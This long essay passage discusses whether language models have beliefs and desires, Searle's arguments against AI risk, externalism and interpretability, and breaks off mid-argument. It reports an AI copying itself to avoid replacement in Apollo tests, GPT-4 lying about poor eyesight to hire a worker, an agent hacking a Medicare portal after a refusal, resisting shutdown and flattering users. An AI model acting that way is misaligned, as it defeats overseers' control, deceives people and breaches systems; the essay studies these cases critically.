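Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that we should describe a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes without ascribing human traits to the model. In their example, a model playing a guessing game says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and regenerates the model's final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, suggesting that it never chose one. This limit does not apply to every system built from a language model, because a model that writes private notes could choose an object and record it.

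*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters available at once. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) similarly describes a model that starts out uncommitted to any set of beliefs and uses the text so far to narrow down what a hypothetical author believes. On this account, the landlord's question leads the model to write as an author who dislikes rent control and the tenant's as one who favors it, but the model itself holds neither view.

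Actors have beliefs of their own, so saying that a model plays roles does not show that it lacks them. The deflationist needs a separate argument that there is no actor behind the roles. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) offers part of one. A simple chatbot cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water, so it cannot fully take part in our practice of checking what is true. The paper makes no metaphysical claim about belief, and allows that caution about using the word "belief" becomes less necessary as systems gain cameras and the ability to act.

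Role play also makes experiments harder to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. So when a researcher describes a scenario to find out what a model believes, the description may change the model's answer.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such roles change a model's internal states. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and collected false claims that each would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. Probes scored the claims on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also presented the claims as the model's own statements, challenged them, and counted how often the model stood by them.

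When the researchers assigned the model a character in the prompt, its statements changed but its internal probe scores changed little. Training Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended 14% of those beliefs when challenged. A more thorough method, which trained the model on a character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that character's voice, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended 62%. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly track how likely or coherent a statement sounds, but the model's responses to challenges, which don't rely on probes, show a similar difference.

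"Only playing a role" therefore describes a model well when a user has told it to be Darwin. It describes the default assistant less well, because developers create that character through extensive training, which can ingrain a role more deeply. For the chatbot that disagrees with itself about rent control, an interpreter like Lewis's could check whether a probe gives the claim the same score in both conversations. Matching scores would support the interpretation that the chatbot is telling each user what they want to hear.

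### Too many minds

A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes minds to too many things. For example, we can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. An interpretationist can reply that we should ascribe beliefs only when doing so predicts behavior better than any simpler description, which it doesn't for a thermostat. Keeling and Street apply this requirement to a model whose only instruction is "You are a pirate". The instruction and the fact that the model predicts text explain its pirate talk well enough, so we don't need to ascribe a pirate's mind to it.

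Richer characters are harder to rule out as separate minds. Keeling and Street imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a talkative bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire for order at court. Keeling and Street still count two minds at the table, not four, because Callum could make all the same predictions from Roberta's wish to enjoy the game and her beliefs about the queen. He could also use these to predict what happens when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules.

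Keeling and Street argue that the same reasoning does not eliminate a chatbot's character in favor of the model behind it, because the model has no unified psychology of its own. Outside conversations between a user and an assistant, the model's outputs often make no sense as the behavior of someone with beliefs and desires. That leaves the character, which emerges in the exchange between user and model, as the only candidate for having them. Keeling and Street also deny that users merely imagine the character, the way the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines a personality for a volleyball. Two people who disagree about how a chatbot's character will respond can ask it and find out, which they could not do with the volleyball.

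Keeling and Street's argument depends on there being no player behind the character. That may be true of the default assistant, but when a user tells the assistant to play Darwin, the assistant is a player, like Roberta. By their reasoning, Darwin then has no mind of his own, and the small change in internal scores that Sturgeon and colleagues found is consistent with this. The number of minds is still enormous, since every sufficiently rich conversation has one that ends when the conversation does. Keeling and Street accept this, and add that a character the model could play but never has is only a potential mind.

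Counting minds becomes stranger if the landlord has the chatbot regenerate its answer and it now defends rent control. Both answers continue the same conversation, so on Chalmers's definition one instance has two successors with opposite quasi-beliefs. People divide like this only in thought experiments, so we are not used to counting minds that do. An interpretationist can say that one pattern of behavior has split into two, and that there may be no further fact about which of them the landlord was talking to before.

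## Whether a machine must really understand to be dangerous

In 2014 Searle drew a reassuring conclusion from his views about minds and programs. He was reviewing *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people, for The New York Review of Books. Such machines, he wrote, would not rise up and kill us "all by themselves", because they would have no motivation and no agency. His argument seems to have four premises:

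1. The danger is that a superintelligent machine will set out to destroy us from malicious motives of its own.
2. This danger exists only if the motives are real. It is not enough for the machine to behave as if it had them.
3. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
4. Computers are not conscious.

Searle accepted that for many purposes, such as flying a plane or winning at chess, only behavior matters. He could easily imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognize, and denied only that a computer could form such a plan itself. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine compares the danger from such robots to the misuse of fire or nuclear reactions.

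Anyone who accepts the four premises should accept his conclusion. The first two are the weakest, and they fail even if Searle is right about consciousness.

### Goals without malice

The first premise misdescribes Bostrom's worry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied to Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It cites two passages by Bostrom that Searle does not mention. In one, Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would have experiences. In the other, he rejects Searle's view that machines cannot have "true intentionality", but adds that the question seems irrelevant to his concerns.

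Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he defends two theses about intelligence in this sense. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps. Even without any ill will toward people, a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire computers and energy, and to stop anyone who might switch it off.

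The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point with decision theory, in a reply that MIRI quotes. He worries about machines that are good at making decisions, meaning that they choose actions with high expected value. Lewis used expected value to infer Karl's desires from his actions. In Russell's case, an engineer first specifies what the machine should value, and the machine then looks for actions that score well by that specification.

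The danger is that the engineer leaves something out. If the score depends on only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between the fields, w, and the river, r, and its only objective is the crop yield, Y, which rises with w:

maximize Y(w), where w + r = 100

The best solution is w = 100 and r = 0. The river runs dry because r does not appear in the objective, and the program can produce this result without any beliefs about fish.

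In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. The online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) quotes this passage.

Under these definitions, an argument for risk does not have to assume that machines are conscious. But the definitions do not establish that language models have goals of the relevant kind, since nobody writes down an objective that a chatbot then uses to choose its actions. We have to study a chatbot's behavior and internal states to find out what it is likely to pursue.

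### Real desires and imitation ones

Even if Bostrom had been worried about malice, Searle would still have to defend his second premise. Hibbard (2014) replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that the danger of AI lies in its behavior, and that whether the machine is conscious is irrelevant. He mentions Google's efforts to make its self-driving cars safe, and describes a machine that seeks people's approval and gets it by modifying them.

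Hibbard is responding partly to Searle's remark that behavior is irrelevant if the inner processes behind it are wrong. Searle was discussing attempts to build an artificial brain, where the remark is reasonable because the aim is to reproduce those processes. It does not apply when people want to know what a machine will do to them.

Searle also overlooks a common kind of accident. He considers people who misuse machines and machines with wills of their own, but a program can do great damage just by being efficient at something its programmers did not intend. MIRI illustrates this with the trading firm Knight Capital, where in 2012 defective code made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

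In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives the most direct reply to the second premise. He accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion, but notes that Searle has conceded that a program on a silicon chip might duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. A person can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so her computer duplicate must be able to form an internal state that plays the same part in its behavior, even if that state is not a real desire. Häggström calls it a "z-desire", where z stands for "zombie".

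He also gives the example of chess programs, which adjust how they value positions by playing many fast games against themselves. A program might come to highly value having both rooks in the same column when the pawns are arranged a certain way. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Pointing out that this is only a z-desire doesn't help its opponent. Searle's verdict that the program wants nothing is an *idle verdict*, one we could reverse without changing any prediction about what the system does.

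The third and fourth premises matter less if the second is false, but people dispute them too. A woman in dreamless sleep still wants to finish her degree, so a desire need not always be conscious. Searle can answer that her desire could become conscious, but a computer's could not. Functionalists will ask why that should matter if the two states otherwise play the same role.

Searle supports the fourth premise partly by claiming that computation exists only relative to an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4. He thinks the output has no significance until a person interprets it. But if a computer opens a floodgate, the water comes out whether or not anyone interprets its symbols. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed that digital systems cannot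 think or know. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi said the pressing problem was what our surroundings increasingly enable such systems to achieve.

### What keeps behavior on course

Searle could have made a better reply. A desire helps explain why a person acts coherently in unfamiliar situations. If a woman who wants to reach a hospital finds the bridge closed, she looks for another way across. Searle says that designers make computers behave *as if* they had a psychology. Perhaps the resemblance holds only in conditions the designers planned for, and a machine without real motives will behave erratically anywhere else. It would then be unlikely to complete anything as long and difficult as taking over the world.

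This reply would make consciousness relevant to danger, because machines without it would be less competent. But it is hard to reconcile with Searle's concession that an unconscious program can duplicate all of a brain's outward behavior. Such a program could also duplicate what the person would do at the closed bridge. To hold both views, Searle would have to say that such programs are possible but that engineers are unlikely to build one.

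MIRI also allows that a machine might need consciousness to plan or to understand other minds as well as we do, since nobody knows what consciousness does for people. If so, unconscious machines should perform worse at these tasks. We could measure how well a machine plans without first deciding whether it is conscious, and we would learn more about the danger from the measurements than from the decision.

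Chess programs keep pursuing a win in positions nobody has seen before because they search through possible moves and evaluate the results. But the rules of chess never change, so this is limited evidence about machines that act in the wider world. Whether a language model keeps pursuing a goal in unfamiliar conditions depends on what it learned in training and how that generalizes. Searle's question is a good one, but real motives are only one possible answer.

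### Whether a chatbot can want to survive

Some recent skeptics doubt that current systems want anything, for reasons that do not depend on the Chinese room. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, checks two popular stories against the records. One is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of how GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human worker and claimed to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and a false name, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight.

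The other story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks. In a 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that it really did not want them to shut it down. The essay traces this story to tests by Apollo Research, whose staff had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and supplied an email explaining how it could copy itself.

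These details weaken both stories. If a model pursues a goal at all costs because someone told it to, we learn little about whether it has goals of its own. But the correction may not apply to the case Hinton had in mind, because he told the writer he relied on a report by Anthropic about its Claude 4 models.

Hinton also gave the writer an argument that does not depend on either story. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people give it. *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter* (Bariach, 2026) quotes Russell making the same point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This is an instance of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

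Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that people do not behave this way. Someone fetching a friend a cup of coffee does not start accumulating resources or making sure nobody can stop her. One could answer that she holds back because she cares about many things besides coffee, while a machine with a single goal would not hold back. But language models learn from human writing, and they may also learn the human habit of doing a job within ordinary limits. Mitchell and Hinton disagree about how capable agents will behave, and researchers can test that without deciding what it means to want something.

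The essay's other main skeptic, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, does offer an account of wanting. He belongs to the "enactive" school, which traces thought to how living things keep themselves alive. A cell must let in food through its membrane without falling apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. In Di Paolo's view, a machine could care about its survival only if it had a body whose parts depended on one another and on their surroundings, and could fail. A chatbot's words don't help keep it in existence. He says a robot that did care might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

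The essay concludes that on this view survival cannot be a subgoal, so Hinton's argument fails. But Hinton's argument requires only an agent that acts to keep itself running when this helps it finish its task, much as a chess program protects its king. Such an agent need not care about existing in the way Di Paolo describes. We could observe the difference, because Hinton's agent should stop protecting itself once the task is done, or if switching it off would help with the task, while Di Paolo's robot would go on protecting itself. If current models do not care about existing, that removes one reason for them to resist shutdown, but they could still resist it to finish a task. Mitchell herself warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could cause catastrophe even if it was only playing a role.

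Talk about what machines want can also draw attention away from more ordinary problems. Bariach describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Journalists asked in headlines whether AI had become conscious, and one who posed as an agent had the most success with a post about an agent's anxiety over death. Cybersecurity researchers were more concerned that the agents might leak personal information or that attackers could impersonate the agents. Bariach thinks that in debates about AI risk, reports of models fighting to survive similarly get more attention than specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective by an unintended shortcut. Yet such shortcuts often underlie the more dramatic behavior.

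### Danger from too little understanding

Other people worry about machines *because* the machines do not understand. One of Mitchell's two main concerns is that we overestimate AI systems and trust them with things we shouldn't. A system may handle every familiar case well and then fail at one that a person would find easy, as did the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not complete a poem in it. Users get little warning of such failures if the system's mistakes are unlike the ones they would make themselves.

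This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns functional understanding, a grasp of connections good enough to carry over to new cases. Suppose Searle's man in the room runs a pharmacy, using a rulebook that always gives him the right advice on combining drugs, even for combinations nobody has tried before. His customers are safe, although he understands none of the advice in Searle's sense. A pharmacist who understands every word on the labels but has confused two drugs with similar names puts her customers in danger, despite having the conscious understanding that he lacks.

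Better functional understanding may reduce some dangers, but not all. Knight Capital's trading code could not recognize that it was ruining the firm, and a program that understood trading better might have stopped. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible foresees that people will try to stop it, so it decides to get rid of them. That machine is dangerous partly because it understands people so well.

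Such a machine would probably also understand that nobody wanted that many paperclips. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine can know exactly what people want without having the goal of giving it to them. Better understanding could therefore prevent an accident like Knight Capital's, but it could also make a machine with the wrong goal more effective.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

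We can say a lot about a harmful action without a theory of meaning, as an incident in Australia shows. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

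OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or set up continuing access. The company's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not notify the agency that runs Medicare until September 10.

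We could replace words such as "tried" and "turned to" with a list of the agent's requests and the servers' responses. The agency could still learn from the list what it had to repair. The list would be the same whether or not the agent had real beliefs and desires in Searle's sense.

The list alone would be less useful for predicting what such an agent might do. When one source refused it, the agent went to another that could serve the same purpose. We could have expected this if we had described the agent as wanting data on medical spending, which is a quasi-desire in Chalmers's terms. The agent's persistence is also some evidence against the idea that behavior without real motives fails when conditions change, although getting around one obstacle is a small test.

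OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), refers to AI behavior that may be "malicious or unintentional". Neither word fits this case well. There is no sign that the agent meant harm, but it did not break in by accident, since breaking in was a way to get data for its task.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a government review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Criminal courts often have to decide what a defendant intended, but under this proposal a court could convict the company based on what the model did and what precautions the company took, without deciding whether the model intended anything.

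## Whether content that depends on history or surroundings explains behavior

To anticipate a breach like the one in Australia, we want to know what an agent is trying to do and what it takes to be true. According to externalists, the answers depend partly on things outside the agent, such as the people who wrote its training text. But those things can affect what the agent does next only by changing its internal workings or the input it receives. In the 1970s, philosophers of psychology noticed the same difficulty about people, and some concluded that a science of behavior should ignore wide content, which is content that can differ between two internally identical individuals.

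### The case for ignoring the outside

In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, Jerry Fodor assumed that thinking is computation and argued that psychologists should therefore study minds as if nothing outside them mattered. He called this policy "methodological solipsism", a name he borrowed from Putnam. His argument relied on what he called the formality condition, which says that a computation handles representations according to their form, roughly their shape, and has no access to what they refer to or whether they are true. His example was a program by Terry Winograd that arranged blocks on request, reported where they were and discussed its plans. The blocks didn't exist, and Winograd had set the machine's memory to what it would have contained if they had. Fodor wrote that all the program's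 beliefs were false and that this made no difference to anything it did.

He also argued from everyday explanations. Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. If that is how he thinks of her, we can expect him to call on his neighbor. But perhaps he wants to meet a girl he believes is in Latvia, when she actually lives next door. It is still true of the girl next door that John wants to meet her, but knowing this barely helps us predict what he will do. Philosophers call the first reading of "John wants to meet the girl next door" *opaque* and the second *transparent*. The opaque reading describes how John represents the girl, which is what affects his behavior.

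Fodor also worried that a psychology of wide content would be impractical. It would need laws connecting thoughts to the things they are about, and he thought it would have to describe those things in the vocabulary of the sciences that study them. Psychologists would need chemistry to explain thoughts about salt, and all of science to explain thoughts in general. This seems too strict, since a doctor who knows no chemistry can usefully report that a patient craves salt.

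Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, argued that if two people are alike atom for atom, even by accident, they share every property that psychology should use to explain behavior. Suppose a student writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. She may know this, or she may only believe it, having heard it from someone who was guessing. She would write the same answer either way, so Stich concluded that psychologists can ignore what knowledge adds to belief.

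Stich then used the principle to argue against explaining behavior by belief. He believed that he had tasted a particular wine, a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A newly made replica of him would say the same, but it would be wrong, because it had never tasted anything. Stich assumed that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief. He and his replica would therefore have different beliefs, even though the psychological states that explain their behavior were the same. So the belief, as we ordinarily identify it, could not explain what they said.

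Stich's 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, concluded that the everyday notion of content has no role in scientific psychology, partly because our ascriptions of content are vague and depend on who makes them. He described Mrs. T, who in old age could still say that President McKinley "was assassinated" but could no longer say whether assassinated people die. Stich thought we would stop saying she believed McKinley was assassinated, although no particular lost memory seems to mark the point where she stopped believing it.

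Stich later changed his mind. In *Replies to Critics*, he acknowledges that successful research on errors of judgment and on autism relies heavily on talk of beliefs and desires. He is puzzled that such a loose notion has not held this research back, and allows that the researchers may be using a different notion that only looks like the everyday one.

### Burge and Dretske reply

Tyler Burge extended externalism from words to thoughts. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991) retells his example of Burt, who believes he has arthritis in his thigh because he doesn't know that arthritis affects only joints. A duplicate of Burt lives in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of diseases, including some that affect the thigh. Burt's belief is about arthritis and is false, while his duplicate's belief is about something else and may well be true. According to the Internet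 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers now deny that content depends on the outside world in such ways. Someone who accepts this can still doubt that the difference between the two men's beliefs explains anything they do.

Fodor defended that doubt by arguing that sciences should classify things by what they can cause. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" whenever his dime was heads up and a "T-particle" whenever it was tails up. He could then reclassify the whole universe by turning over the dime, without changing how anything in it behaved. He thought classifying mental states by wide content was just as pointless.

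Burge agreed that "causation is local," but he denied that classification has to be. Although the world affects us only through our senses, we can still classify our internal states by what normally causes them. Egan supports him with examples from other sciences. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. She thinks the label "H-particle" is flawed because it explains nothing that physics did not already explain, not because it depends on a distant coin. Wide content is therefore justified only if it explains something.

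Burge thought that the study of vision explains behavior using content that depends on surroundings. David Marr's theory describes how the visual system infers three-dimensional shapes from flat images. Many shapes could produce the same images, so the system relies on assumptions that usually hold in our surroundings, such as that moving objects are rigid. Burge argued that Marr identified visual states by what normally causes them, so that the same brain states could represent different things in a world with different optical laws. Egan doubts that the theory identifies states by their content at all. She concludes that psychology could classify states by their surroundings but, given its goals, probably won't.

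Burge also replied to the worry that wide content cannot cause anything. He argued that we learn what causes what from explanations that work, and that everyday psychological explanations work well. Their success is a good reason to think that beliefs cause actions, but a weaker reason to think that the wide part of a belief helps cause them, because in everyday life people whose beliefs are about different things almost always differ internally as well.

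Fred Dretske tried to show that history explains behavior in a way Fodor and Stich had overlooked. When a driver turns a key and the engine starts, the turn of the key explains why the engine started at that moment. To explain why the key starts the engine instead of sounding the horn, we have to mention the person who wired the car. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske called the first kind of cause "triggering" and the second "structuring". Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone. An internal state now triggers the movement because, during training, that state carried the information that the tone was sounding. The rat's history therefore explains why the state makes the rat press the lever.

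Training wires a language model in a similar sense. If a state in a medical chatbot makes it write that a dose is safe, the texts and raters used in training explain how the state came to have that effect. Fodor and Stich could accept this, because a mechanic who can see the wiring can predict what the key will do without knowing who installed the wiring.

### A test for idle verdicts

The mechanic's position suggests a way to test whether a verdict is idle, so that reversing it would change no prediction. Hold the model's weights and input fixed, change only what the theory of content cares about, and see whether any predicted output changes. If a theory makes content depend on history, its verdict is idle when

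P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula compares probabilities because most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random. "Weights" also covers the model's design and software settings, and "input" covers everything the model receives, including files, images and search results. With these definitions, the two sides are always equal, because history can affect the output only through the weights or the input.

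Suppose one model is trained on Earth and another on Twin Earth, both on text written before anyone knew chemistry, and the two collections of text match letter for letter. If both models start from the same random numbers and process the text in the same order, they end up with the same weights. According to many externalists, "water" refers to H₂O in the first model's answers and to XYZ in the second's. Yet if we ask both models whether to boil water before drinking it, any given answer is equally likely from either model.

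Suppose the models later run laboratories, and an instrument shows "H₂O" to one and "XYZ" to the other. Their outputs may now differ, but so do their inputs, and we can predict the difference in outputs from the instrument readings without knowing what "water" referred to.

Teleosemantics also implies that a trained model's states have content, but that those of the Swamp LLM, a copy of it that arose by chance, do not. If someone replaced a pharmacy's trained model with the Swamp LLM overnight, the new machine's states would lack content according to teleosemantics, but customers could expect the same advice as before.

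This test does not settle whether a verdict is true. For example, a perfectly forged banknote buys as much as a real one but is not money. Someone may also care about content for reasons other than prediction. The test applies differently to functional role theories, because we cannot change the causes and effects of a model's internal states while holding its weights and inputs fixed. If functionalists reverse their verdict about what a state does, they must expect the model to work differently inside, and usually to behave differently on some input.

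### When history is evidence about the weights

Few people are in the mechanic's position with a large language model. Many users cannot see the weights, and nobody can read off from billions of numbers what a model will say about a particular drug. Someone who doesn't know the weights, w, has to average over the possibilities:

P(output | input, history) = Σ P(output | w, input) × P(w | history)

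The sum runs over all the weights the model might have. History makes some weights more likely than others, so P(output | input, history) can differ from P(output | input).

Suppose researchers discover that 30 milligrams a day of some drug damages the liver. Half the chatbots on the market learned from text written before the discovery, and they call this dose safe in 90% of their answers. The other half learned from later text and call it safe in 10%. If a pharmacist does not know which kind she has bought, she should expect the answer "safe" with probability

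0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If she learns that her chatbot's text ended before the discovery, the probability rises to 0.9. She could also ask the chatbot about the dose a thousand times and count the answers. After that, she would learn little more about this question from the date, though it might still help with questions she has not tried.

The chance copy shows that how much a model's history helps us predict its behavior depends on what else we know about the model. If an engineer learns only that a model's weights are random numbers and that nobody has trained it, she should expect gibberish, which is what practically every such model except this one would produce. If she then finds that its weights match the trained model's, she should expect sensible medical advice, and the copy's origin no longer gives her any reason to expect otherwise.

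A fact about a model's history can be evidence about its weights only if it left a trace in them. The composition of the liquid on Twin Earth left no trace, because nobody who wrote the training text knew it, so learning the formula would not help us predict the model's behavior. Philosophers design twin cases so that the external difference has no internal effect, but in real histories such differences usually do have one. For example, if the raters who trained a chatbot had a false belief about a drug, their belief probably changed the weights.

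This is why teleosemantics can lead people to useful questions even where its verdicts about content don't help explain behavior. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning makes a model's states track human beliefs. If so, we should expect errors wherever the raters were mistaken. We should expect the same errors whether the states represent the raters' beliefs or misrepresent the drug.

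A model's training history also helps developers build a better one. If a chatbot calls a harmful dose safe, its developers could, in principle, trace the calculation that produced the word "safe", but they would learn more about what to do next by finding out that the raters had relied on an outdated handbook. Dretske wanted this kind of explanation because it explains why the state came to have this effect. Developers can also use it to prevent the same error in the next round of training.

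### Two accounts named Acme

An agent can make a mistake in an ordinary office because two things share a name, as they do on Twin Earth. Suppose the manager of a wholesale company tells an agent to close "the Acme account". She means Acme Tools, which has not ordered anything for three years. The company also has an account for Acme Foods, which provides meals for a hospital. The agent searches the customer database for "Acme", finds both accounts, and closes the first one listed. That is the Acme Foods account, because the database lists the most recently active customer first. As a result, Acme Foods does not receive its next delivery.

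To predict which delivery the agent will cancel, we have to know how it gets from the name to a record. It might take the first result, look for clues in earlier messages or ask the manager which Acme she means. If we know the procedure and what the search returned, we can work out which account number the agent will send to the database. A theory of reference adds nothing to that prediction, because the agent cancels the same delivery whichever company its "Acme" refers to. One externalist may say that it refers to Acme Tools, since the agent took the name from the manager, and another may say that it refers to Acme Foods, since the agent opened that record.

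What the *manager's* word refers to matters more. The agent made a mistake because the manager meant Acme Tools, and we would establish that by looking at what she had been reading and whom she had been talking to. We can do so without deciding whether the agent's own words refer to anything.

Surroundings can also determine who gets hurt when two agents do exactly the same thing. Suppose two companies run identical copies of the agent, and each has only one customer called Acme. Both copies receive the same instruction and send the command "close Acme". At one company this removes an unused record, and at the other it interrupts a hospital's meals. So even if we know the output, we may need more information to predict the harm:

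P(harm | output, surroundings) ≠ P(harm | output)

Egan has a similar example, in which a company builds two identical answering machines. One is made for single people and greets callers with "I love you." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and greets callers with "Isle of View." The machines make the same sounds, but the meaning of each message depends on where the machine is. Someone who examined only the machines could not tell which message was which. Similarly, an inspector who examined only the agents' weights could not tell which hospital was at risk. To find out, the inspector would need a copy of each company's database, but not a theory of content.

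Fodor's two readings also apply here. On the transparent reading, the agent may be trying to close the account that feeds a hospital. We could not predict its commands from this description, since it may have no information about whom Acme Foods serves, though the hospital would still want to know. Fodor was right that the opaque reading is better for predicting what John will do, but we need the transparent one to warn the girl next door that someone is looking for her.

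### Chalmers on reading a model's attitudes

If an operator could read the agent's goal before it acted, she could stop it from closing the wrong account. Most research on the insides of language models looks for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should identify *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is so, wanting it to be so, or being 80% confident that it is. He argues that concepts are not enough because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, since a system that represents that a war has begun might believe this or have war as a goal.

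Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record a model's most important attitudes over time. While a program played chess, its log might show that its goal was to win, that it was 80% confident a certain queen move would win, and that it then adopted the goal of making that move. He expects thought logging to take decades to develop. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows the log to contain "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

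Current methods provide only parts of such a log. In one experiment, researchers found activations in the language model GPT-J that were important for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They altered the model so that it answered "Rome", and it also began to advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It is hard to say whether a log of this model should include the belief that the tower is in Rome.

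Researchers who use probes must usually choose in advance which propositions to look for, and need examples in which they know whether those propositions are true. A newer method finds the names and countries mentioned in a short text and then works out which ones the model has linked, so it can recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. But it covers only a few kinds of fact, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. A model's written chain of thought is already in sentences, but it may leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

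Externalism makes the task harder. If a log entry reads "believes that there is water in the tank" and "water" has wide content, we could know all of the model's weights and activations and still not know whether the entry is correct. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this. Researchers could give the logging system facts about the model's surroundings, though it may be unclear which facts it needs, and some may be unknown. They could record only narrow content, which depends on internal states alone. Or they could use facts about the surroundings where they have them, and otherwise replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". He thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability.

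An example by Brian Loar, which Egan discusses, supports him. We find a diary entry whose author decided not to swim because the water was too rough. We don't know whether she lived on Earth or Twin Earth, but we understand why she stayed on the beach and can guess what she would do on the next rough day. The same explanation covers both possible authors, and separate explanations for H₂O and XYZ would miss what the two authors have in common.

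Wide content can also hide a difference that affects behavior. Loar imagines Paul, who speaks English and believes he has arthritis in his ankles. In Paris he hears of "arthrite", does not realize this is French for arthritis, and decides he has that too. Paul thinks he should take aspirin for arthritis, but he does not think so about "arthrite". If we knew only which disease his beliefs were about, we could not explain this difference. Language models can have similar gaps. Chalmers notes that the method used on GPT-J seemed to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so changing a model's output about one might not change its output about the other.

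One drawback of narrow content is that there is no agreed way to write it down. The phrase "the clear liquid around here" still depends on surroundings, like the word it replaces, because "here" refers to different places for different speakers. If the log of the wholesaler's agent read "goal: close the first account in the search results", the operator could predict the next command but would have to look at the results to see that it would close Acme Foods's account.

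It may therefore be best to record both wide and narrow content where possible. In *Content for psychology*, Carruthers finds the case for wide content in human psychology weak, but he thinks such content suits some everyday purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks selection fixes what a state refers to can still accept a useful notion of narrow content.

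### Instructions and truth are about the world

An externalist can object that focusing on outputs leaves out what people want from a model. They want its statements to be true and its actions to carry out their instructions. "Close the Acme account" is an instruction about a certain customer, not about whichever record the agent associates with the name. Likewise, whether a chatbot's advice about a drug is true depends on the drug. We therefore need wide terms to say what it means for these systems to work properly.

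Fodor himself discussed a contrast that helps to show what is right about this. Compare two rules for the pharmacy's chatbot:

- If the dose is harmful, warn the patient.
- If you believe that the dose is harmful, warn the patient.

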